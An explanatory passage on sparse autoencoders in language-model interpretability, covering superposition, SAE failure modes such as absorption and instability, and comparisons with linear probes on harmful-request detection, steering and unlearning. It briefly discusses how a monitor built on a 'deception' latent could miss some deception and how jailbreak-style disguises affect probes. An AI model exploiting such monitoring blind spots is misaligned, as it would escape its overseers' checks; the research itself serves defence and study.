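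Researchers call these errors interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a space has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Each neuron adds one dimension, so if there are more features than neurons, some feature directions must overlap. Replacing negative readings with zero removes much of the interference when features are sparse. Without a step like this, a network would need far more neurons, nearly the square of the number of features active at once, to give correct readings for every combination of features.

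In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks and found that the networks learned to store features this way. The directions often formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The researchers thought it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### From activation to code and back

If language models use superposition, an activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of whichever features are present. Researchers can see the sum, but not the directions or the weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates both. It has one hidden layer, often 16 to 64 times as wide as the activation vector. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a code z, which has one number for each latent, and its decoder turns the code into a reconstruction â:

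z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b) + c)

â = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_enc contains a list of weights for each latent, like the weights of a linear probe, and c contains a constant for each latent, which can act as a threshold. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and b is a fixed starting point that the decoder adds back at the end. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

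loss = squared error between a and â + λ × sum of the entries of z

where λ determines how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy.

To follow a vector through, suppose an SAE has learned the three colour directions and uses them in both the encoder and the decoder. Let b = (1, 1), let c be −0.1 for every latent, and let λ = 0.2. Now give it the activation vector a = (−0.2, 2.6):

1. Subtracting b gives (−1.2, 1.6).
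2. Multiplying this by each colour's direction gives −1.2 for red, 2 for green and −0.56 for blue.
3. Adding c gives −1.3, 1.9 and −0.66. ReLU removes the negative numbers, so z = (0, 1.9, 0), and only the green latent is active.
4. The reconstruction is 1.9 × (−0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (−0.14, 2.52).
5. The squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, so the loss is 0.39.

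The penalty is the only reason to favour this code. The code (1.2, 3, 1) uses all three colours and rebuilds the vector perfectly, but its penalty is 1.04. The penalty also makes SAEs trained this way underestimate how active their latents are, which researchers call shrinkage. For example, a code of exactly 2 for green would rebuild the vector perfectly, but its loss would be 0.40, slightly more than 0.39. A newer design, the TopK SAE, doesn't need the penalty because it keeps only the k largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero.

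### How latents get their labels

Training gives each latent a direction but doesn't label it. To label a latent, researchers collect the passages of text that activate it most strongly and ask a person, or more often a language model, what the passages have in common. They can test the label by having another language model use it to predict whether the latent will be active on new passages. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

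This only tests what activates the latent, so researchers also change its activation to find out what it does. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a latent that is active on computer code that adds numbers, even if the code only calls another function that does the adding. They prompted the model with a function that multiplies two numbers and asked for the function's output for 1 and 2. The model gave the correct answer, 2. When they set the latent to five times its usual maximum, the model gave 3, with an explanation that the function returns a sum.

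### Dictionaries with millions of latents

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer language model. They broke down the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported similar success with language models that year.

Eight months after Bricken's paper, Templeton and colleagues did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Some latents were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million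 tokens. About 2 percent were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents.

Openly available dictionaries tend to be much smaller. Gemma Scope, a set Google released in 2024 for its Gemma models, includes some with about a million latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, October 2026) compared hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents.

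### Concepts that the dictionary lacks

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that even the largest dictionary has latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. To look for a concept's latent, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described each latent from the texts that activate it, and a person judged whether the description was specifically about the concept.

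Whether a concept has its own latent depends largely on how often people write about it. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A concept that appears once in every N tokens of the training data has a roughly even chance of being included in a dictionary with N working latents. For the largest dictionary, N is about 12 million. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The researchers think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. With their methods, finding the features of every layer would take more computing power than training Claude did.

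The reconstruction can include a concept that has no latent of its own, because several latents can identify it together. One latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would be enough to pick out New York City. The 60 percent is therefore the share of boroughs with their own latent, and it doesn't measure how much of Claude's information about London the dictionary captures.

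Nobody knows how many features Claude has, so researchers can't estimate what fraction of them a dictionary contains. The Human Genome Project could estimate how much of the genome its draft covered because geneticists knew roughly how long the genome was. Templeton and colleagues aren't sure that "all the features" is even the right way to think about what a dictionary should cover.

### Activity that no latent explains

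It is easier to measure how much of the activation vector an SAE fails to rebuild. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in two Gemma models and a Llama model. For one layer of the larger Gemma model, they fitted a curve to the unexplained share of the variance in dictionaries of different sizes:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

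where W is the number of latents. The formula gives about 31 percent for a dictionary with 16,000 latents and 22 percent for one with a million. As W grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first term doesn't change. If the trend continues, then at this level of sparsity even an enormous dictionary would leave almost a fifth of the variance unexplained. The largest dictionary they used had about a million latents, so this is a long extrapolation.

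The part of an activation vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct, its error, is surprisingly predictable. Depending on the SAE, a linear function of the original vector could predict 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error and 70 to 95 percent of the variance in its size. Larger SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The part of the error that no linear formula could predict, about 12 percent of the total variance in the Gemma layer, stayed almost the same as the dictionaries grew. A new SAE trained on this part alone rebuilt its input poorly, and its latents were harder to interpret. This suggests that larger dictionaries won't simply turn the remaining error into more latents of the usual kind. Leaving this part out also made the language model's predictions worse, by about as much as one would expect from its size, so it isn't harmless noise.

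One possible reason is that some features span more than one direction. Researchers have found, for example, that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE can only approximate the circle, using several separate latents, and its list of latents doesn't show that they belong together.

### One concept, many entries

A larger dictionary adds missing concepts and also divides existing ones. The smallest of the three Claude dictionaries has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. It resembles the choice between coarse and fine types in a cell census and isn't a serious problem on its own, since someone who wants fewer categories can group the entries.

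In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach a single correct list of features. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no entry breaks down into simpler ones).

To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If an added latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it contains information the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE probably contained that information already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Larger dictionaries had both kinds of latent. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in an SAE with 768.

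To test whether latents can be broken into smaller parts, researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 SAE latents from GPT-2. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each direction from a few of its own 2,304 entries. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the pieces picked the original latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the pieces don't fully replace the original latents.

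The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to combine features that occur together into one latent. Suppose a network represents blue and square as perpendicular directions, and both are present with a strength of 1. If the SAE has a latent for each, the penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" latent that points halfway between them can rebuild the same vector with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary may therefore have nine latents for the combinations, even though the network itself still represents the six colours and shapes separately.

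### Entries with holes in them

The same incentive can produce labels that are wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word. One latent for a Gemma model seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the model can identify that word's first letter.

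A latent for the word "short" was active instead. The researchers switched off latents one at a time, and switching off this one had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the part of the latent's direction that stands for "starts with S", switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the information about the letter. Since "short" always starts with S, one latent can represent both facts at a lower penalty than two. The general "starts with S" latent must then stay inactive on "short" to avoid counting the letter twice.

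To confirm the cause, Chanin and colleagues made artificial data from four known features. When the features appeared independently, the SAE found all four. When one feature appeared only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature was inactive whenever the specific feature was present. They found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

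Unlike splitting, which gives us too many entries, absorption gives us an entry whose label has unknown exceptions. This would matter a great deal if someone used a latent labelled "deception" to monitor a model, because the latent might stay inactive on some kinds of deception. Looking at the texts that activate the latent most strongly wouldn't reveal these exceptions, since they don't activate it at all.

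### Another random start, another dictionary

Two laboratories that sequence the same DNA should get the same sequence, but SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025. The features differ because training begins with random numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 review, still lists this instability among the ways SAEs fail.

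Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the problem of finding a sparse dictionary need not have a unique solution. To test whether SAEs find the right dictionary, they created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 features were active in each activation vector. They trained SAEs of four leading designs, setting the number of latents and the sparsity to the correct values.

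In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, which researchers would normally consider respectable, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. In an easier version, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent. Another design, BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features at a similarity of 0.8 or more.

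So an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well even when most of its latents are wrong. The share of wrong latents in real dictionaries may differ from 91 percent, because the artificial features were unrelated to one another, unlike features in language, and 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions may be more or less crowded than the features of a real model. The success of TopK also shows that the failure is avoidable.

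### Sensible labels without learned features

Researchers have no list of the true features in a real language model to check an SAE against, so they have relied on interpretability scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on both the original and the randomized models and scored 100 latents from each SAE.

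In many cases the scores were similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise instead of words, and the scores were close to chance. The scores can therefore show whether latents follow a regular property of the text, but not whether the network learned it. A random network still responds differently to different words, and an SAE can pick up those differences.

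Each latent in the randomized models tended to be active on only one or a few distinct tokens, while latents in the later layers of the trained models were active on a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. This suggests that SAEs do find something the models learned in training, but that the usual score doesn't measure it.

Korznikov and colleagues also left the language model unchanged and prevented the SAE from learning properly. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones have 0). This restricted SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE, and was about as good at changing one fact about a city without changing others.

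This restriction still left the latents plenty of room to learn. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start. Nearly every feature is almost perpendicular to a latent's random start, because the space has 2,304 dimensions.

SAEs whose directions could not change at all are a better test, and they did noticeably worse. In one comparison, they accounted for 58 percent of the variance, while normal SAEs accounted for 85 percent. On the test of changing facts, they scored around 0.6, while normal SAEs scored above 0.7. But they did almost as well on whether a single latent detects a given concept, probably because among more than 70,000 random directions, a few will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not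 of SAEs themselves.

### What newer designs have repaired

Dead latents are much less of a problem than they were. Only about 0.1 percent of latents were dead in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained normally, compared with 65 percent in the largest Claude dictionary. TopK and similar designs also avoid the penalty that causes shrinkage.

Absorption has been harder to fix. One promising attempt is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. It consists of several dictionaries nested inside one another, and during training each has to rebuild the activation vector by itself. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", it has no specific latent to cover "short" when the general one fails to fire. In the synthetic test, however, Matryoshka was one of the three designs that recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features.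 It found slightly more of the mid-frequency features than the others did, but missed some of the most common ones.

Most SAE evaluations give every latent equal weight, although a few latents are far more active than the rest. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently active latents typically accounted for 7.8 percent of all latent activity on an input, and in some SAEs for more than 30 percent. These dominant latents tended to be harder to interpret than the others, and more of them were near-duplicates. An average score can therefore make a dictionary look better than it is, because the entries with the worst labels contribute most. Increasing the sparsity often makes this imbalance worse. In 17 of the 18 groups of GPT-2 dictionaries that Zhang and Wang compared, sparser SAEs relied more heavily on a few dominant latents.

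Zhang and Wang also want a dictionary to be complete, and they measure completeness by how well the dictionary rebuilds the activations. The synthetic experiments give good reason to distrust that measure. All four designs rebuilt activations about equally well, but one recovered about five times as many true features as the others.

### Complete for what purpose?

A list of neurons is already complete if "complete" means that we can rebuild the activations from it, because each neuron's activation is one entry of the activation vector. Researchers gave up this kind of completeness to get parts that are easier to name.

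A list could instead be complete if it has an entry for every concept the model uses, but researchers would have to decide what counts as one concept. San Francisco could be one entry or eleven, and Einstein could be one entry or a combination of six. Leask and colleagues found no dictionary size that settles these questions, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. By that standard, a dictionary could be complete for studying how a model handles geography but useless for studying how it writes code.

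Completeness is easiest to check against an existing list of what should be there, such as the London boroughs. But the categories people list may not match the ones a model uses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* mentions a model that other researchers had trained to play the board game Othello. It represented which pieces belonged to the player whose turn it was and which to the opponent, rather than which were black and which were white, as the researchers had first assumed. A dictionary with exactly those features would have done badly on a checklist of black and white pieces.

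## SAE latents against linear probes and other simple methods

Another way to test SAEs is to use them for practical tasks. If the latents match features that the model uses, they should help with tasks such as detecting harmful requests or removing dangerous knowledge from a model. For detection, the obvious alternative is a linear probe, which needs labelled examples but no dictionary.

### Why a few latents might beat the whole activation vector

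Suppose we train a linear probe to detect spam, and most of the spam in the training data happens to end with an exclamation mark. The probe may learn to detect exclamation marks and then miss any spam without them. Researchers call such a cue spurious because it predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

Researchers expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to generalize better than a probe on the whole activation vector, especially when the training data are scarce or flawed. A probe on the whole vector can easily learn spurious cues. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the vector has 3,584 entries, so the probe has 3,584 weights and can usually fit every label in a set of 1,000 training examples, including the wrong ones. A probe on only 16 latents is much less able to fit spurious cues and wrong labels. If one of those latents represents spam and gets most of the weight, the probe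 should also work on new kinds of spam.

There was also reason to expect probes on SAE latents to do worse than probes on the activation vector. An SAE computes its latents from that vector, so they contain only part of its information. Their correspondence to meaningful concepts would have to make up for the loss.

### 113 yes-or-no tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets that each ask a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. Some of the questions are easy, such as whether the text contains the phrase "living room". Others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. The researchers built their SAE probes in four steps:

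1. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and took the activation vector at the last token, in a layer about halfway through the model.
2. They encoded this vector with a published SAE. They used dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents.
3. For each latent, they compared its average activation on the "yes" and "no" examples, and kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference.
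4. They fitted a weighted sum of those latents to the labels, with a penalty on large weights.

The baselines for the SAE probes were five methods that use the activation vector directly. One was logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe. Another applied logistic regression after reducing the vector to its main directions of variation. The other three were nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar examples), a large set of small decision trees, and a small neural network.

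The researchers scored each method by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. If two "yes" examples score 3 and 2, and two "no" examples score 2.5 and 1, three of the four possible yes-no pairs are in the right order (all but 2 and 2.5), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

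With this many methods and datasets, SAE probes were bound to win sometimes by luck. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to the five standard methods improved results, a comparison they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUC on a validation set (data held back from training) and measured its AUC on a separate test set. They did this once with only the five standard methods and once with SAE probes included.

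With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test AUC went down slightly. Each additional method makes it more likely that one will do well on the validation set by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues were not surprised by the result, since linear probes already work well when there are plenty of good examples. They expected SAE probes to do better when the data were worse.

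### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and unfamiliar data

The researchers made the tasks harder by cutting the number of training examples to as few as two, or by varying the share of "yes" examples from 5 to 95 percent. SAE probes were now selected from the quiver for up to 40 datasets, but on average this brought no meaningful improvement. The researchers also randomly flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this corrupts the validation set too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results in all these conditions.

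One possible reason for the failure on small datasets is that choosing 16 latents out of 131,000 can itself cause overfitting. With only a handful of examples, many irrelevant latents will happen to be more active on the "yes" examples.

The hypothesis's clearest prediction was about test data that differ in kind from the training data. For eight of the tasks, the researchers trained probes as usual and tested them on 300 altered examples. For instance, they translated some texts into another language and replaced some historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these examples.

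The "living room" task shows one way this can happen. A single latent, which a language model had labelled as mentions of living rooms or parlours, detected the English phrase with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then had the phrase translated into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The label fit the examples it was based on but left out that the latent works mainly in English.

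The researchers also checked whether spurious latents caused the losses from the change in data. For three of the tasks, a language model read the descriptions of the eight latents in the probe and ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on two of the three, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses, so most of the losses seem to come from the relevant latents themselves.

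An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic, in 2024, found that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes on raw activations at detecting biological misuse. It used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent. But those baselines could not use the earlier tokens. When they added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to, SAE probes beat the baselines only 8.7 percent of the time.

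Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had wanted SAEs to outperform the alternatives. In a blog post about the study, they write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared once they had worked equally hard on the alternative.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a study of a single task, detecting whether a user wants a chatbot to help with something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, with 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Some of the harmful requests were disguised by surrounding text meant to get past the model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful because they quoted a harmful request but only asked for something like a word count. The researchers used another 3,850 examples, from different datasets and with different disguises,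 to test how well the probes generalized.

A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

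The published SAEs were trained on ordinary text rather than conversations, so they may have lacked latents for what people ask of chatbots. Further training on conversations closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

Their most informative experiment removed the limit on the number of latents. They used the SAE to rebuild each activation vector from all its active latents, then trained an ordinary linear probe on the reconstruction. On familiar data, this probe's AUC was at most 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original vector. On the unfamiliar examples, it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. The SAE must therefore leave out information that helps a probe recognize harmful intent in new disguises, and tests on familiar data alone would not have shown this.

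Smith and colleagues cite a study by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, in which linear probes also detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. But they caution against assuming that linear probes will do better on every kind of unfamiliar data.

### Steering a model with a latent

Researchers can use a concept's direction to steer a model as well as to detect the concept. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text, to make it write about the concept. This intervention tests whether the direction affects the output.

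*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma models. The concepts, 500 for each of four model layers, came from the published labels of the SAEs' latents. A language model generated 144 training examples for each concept. To score steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

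| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning the model (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen from the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means, one of the simplest methods, subtracts the average activation vector of the "no" examples from that of the "yes" examples and uses the result as the direction. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. Fine-tuning means training the model further, in this case on texts that contain the concept.

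The detection results are better evidence about the labels than about the latents. A latent detected the concept in its label with an AUC of only 0.695, but the best latent for each concept, chosen using the training examples, reached 0.917. So the dictionary usually had a good latent for the concept, but often not the one with that label. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. The task was also fairly easy, since counting the words in the text, without looking inside the model, gave an AUC of 0.914.

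The methods ranked differently on steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents. Choosing latents from the examples made them much better at detection and slightly worse at steering. Both results fit the earlier finding that a probe can read information that the network never uses. The paper's own method trains one direction to both detect the concept and steer, and it did well on both, scoring 0.938 for detection and 0.543 for steering.

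Telling the model what to write about worked much better than any of the methods that add a direction. This comparison is fair for someone who only wants the model to write about a given topic, such as baseball, though some researchers consider it unfair because chatbots are trained to follow instructions.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Steering can also push a model away from a topic. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology from two small Gemma models. They tested the models on 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. One model answered 560 correctly, but it would get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing. They therefore kept only the 172 questions the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options.

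The first latent tested is active on text about natural selection and adaptation. Setting it to zero made no noticeable difference, even on a question that strongly activated it. Forcing it down to about −20 made the model switch to a wrong answer with more than 99 percent confidence. In normal use, the latent is never negative, and its highest activation was about 11. Forcing it to −20 was therefore a much more drastic change than removing it, and the result doesn't show that the model normally depends on the latent to answer the question.

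Forcing down 10 or 20 latents at once removed much of the knowledge that the test measures. Farrell and colleagues compared this with RMU, which retrains some of the model's weights to scramble its activations on dangerous topics. For a similar amount of forgetting, the SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history, but less to its predictions of ordinary web text.

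They also checked whether the latents' directions mattered. Whenever one of the chosen latents was active, they pushed the activations along a random latent's direction instead. This removed much less of the knowledge in one model, but just as much in the other. In the second model, the chosen latents may therefore have served only to detect the topic, and almost any large disturbance may have been enough to remove the knowledge.

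### Retests in 2026

If SAE probes did poorly in 2025 because the dictionaries were not good enough, better dictionaries should improve the results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a newer design and reports clear gains over older SAEs on a different set of tests, but only marginal gains on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes the training to discourage SAEs from learning shortcuts. This made SAE probes substantially better on unfamiliar data, but probes on the original activations still beat them.

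Steering has improved more. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the labels caused the poor scores in *AxBench*. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They gave a latent a tag as its label if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though below prompting.

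This supports the view that the original test underestimated the latents, but the comparison favors them. By keeping only the best matches, the researchers left out any topic for which the dictionary has no good latent, while *AxBench* used a random sample of labels. The LoRA score also comes from the older set of concepts. Prompting did better on the new topics too, so they may just be easier. More surprisingly, latents chosen only for matching a tag steered nearly as well as latents that had also been checked for their effects. For these popular topics, what activates a latent was a good guide to what it does. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless describe steering as controlled damage to the model and don't expect it to replace prompting.

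SAEs have also had a success in unlearning. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, leave the model's weights unchanged and use the latents only to detect forbidden topics. If a weighted sum of latent activity suggests that the model is moving into one, the system answers "I don't know." On a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, this method suppressed more of the knowledge than RMU and three other retraining methods, while the score on a broad test of academic subjects stayed within 1 percent of the original.

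This result is good evidence for guarding a model instead of retraining it, but weaker evidence for the SAE dictionary, because all the rival methods in the comparison change the model's weights. The alarm is a detector, and linear probes have usually been the better detectors, so a probe on the original activations might do the same job. One advantage of latents is that the researchers could see which ones had set off a false alarm. Some of these responded to the style of the forbidden answers and not to their content.

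*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. It recommends returning to an older technique, sparse coding, that searches for the best sparse code for each input instead of computing it in one step.

### Would a perfect dictionary have won?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiments don't test whether SAEs find the right features. In his view, they test whether detectors work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thinks that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly and completely into concepts people understand, a probe on a few of its latents might not generalize much better than an ordinary probe.

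A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that whether a request counts as harmful depends on the sum of 100 independent, equally important features. Even if a perfect dictionary has a latent for each feature, a probe limited to 20 latents can account for only 20 percent of the variation in the sum. A linear probe on the whole activation vector can use all 100 features. Height works in roughly this way. A polygenic score predicts it by adding up thousands of small effects without explaining any of them.

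A perfect dictionary would also contain spurious features. If it has a latent for spam, it presumably has one for exclamation marks, and the procedure for choosing latents would not favor the spam latent if both predict the label equally well. Smith and colleagues list this among their possible explanations, and say they are now less sure that even an ideal SAE should have outperformed linear probes.

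The model's concept may also differ from the labellers'. One reader of the DeepMind study imagined that the model has a concept of "schmarmful intent", which agrees with the labellers' idea of harmful intent 98 percent of the time. A latent for schmarmful intent would match the labels less well than a linear probe, because the probe is trained on them. But someone who wants to understand the model needs to know about schmarmful intent, since the model acts on that concept. The reader suggested instead comparing how well latents and probes predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of a parts list, though a probe trained on the model's refusals might well do better there too.

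Neel Nanda, who worked on both probing studies, replied to Marks that no single experiment had changed his mind. He cited several failed attempts to use SAEs, a growing list of known flaws, and the fact that most successes were in narrow or contrived settings. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding a use for them should not be so hard. He would have been content if SAE probes had come a close second, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the dictionary lacked the right concepts. He left open whether this was because the SAEs were poor or because the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept. The findings contributed to his team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

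Marks is right about the comparisons where a probe could use only a few latents. His objection doesn't apply to the reconstruction experiment, because that probe could use everything the dictionary had captured. If the dictionary were perfect, the reconstruction would equal the original vector, and probes on each would do equally well. They didn't, so this dictionary was incomplete in a way that mattered for an important task.

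Performing worse than a linear probe doesn't make a dictionary a worse explanation than the probe. A probe finds one direction for a concept someone has already chosen, and its success doesn't show how the model computes or uses that concept. Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only as a detector. The comparisons are better evidence about whether the dictionary's entries are accurate. They showed that a latent for living rooms doesn't respond to French, that many latents are poor detectors of what their labels describe, and that information about harmful intent is missing. Any explanation built from these entries would have the same faults.

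### Finding what nobody was looking for

Researchers training a linear probe must first decide what to look for and collect examples of it. An SAE requires neither, so it may be most useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) makes this argument and points out that the negative results for SAEs come from tasks where the concept was known in advance. It suggests using SAEs to look for unsuspected biases in a model's output, or for patterns in medical data that predict a patient's health.

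The probing studies contain several small discoveries of this kind. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for telling harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set included questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods. This probably helped the linear probe as well, since it might otherwise have learned the same spurious cues.

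Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent that responded mostly to full stops did well because the AI's texts were more likely to end with one. In another dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or not, a latent's predictions repeatedly conflicted with the labels. Many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical, including "An example of these substances be tobacco." A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences gave a different answer from the label for a quarter of them. On those sentences, the latent was right considerably more often than logistic regression.

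In both cases, the researchers later found the same problem without an SAE. They ran the linear probe for AI writing on more than two million tokens of ordinary text, saw that it was most active on punctuation, and could have guessed the flaw from that. The latents made the problem easier to notice, partly because public websites already list what activates each one. Kantamneni and Engels doubt that checking a linear probe's activations would reveal a spurious cue if it were only the second or third most important thing the probe had learned. A linear probe combines all its cues into one score instead of listing them separately as an SAE probe does.

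The same trade-off appears outside language models. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies an SAE to a neural network trained on data from a neutrino detector. A linear probe could predict the error in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the researchers' tests for this. But the SAE had separate latents for clean signals and auxiliary detector activity, which a standard method for finding the main directions of variation had merged.

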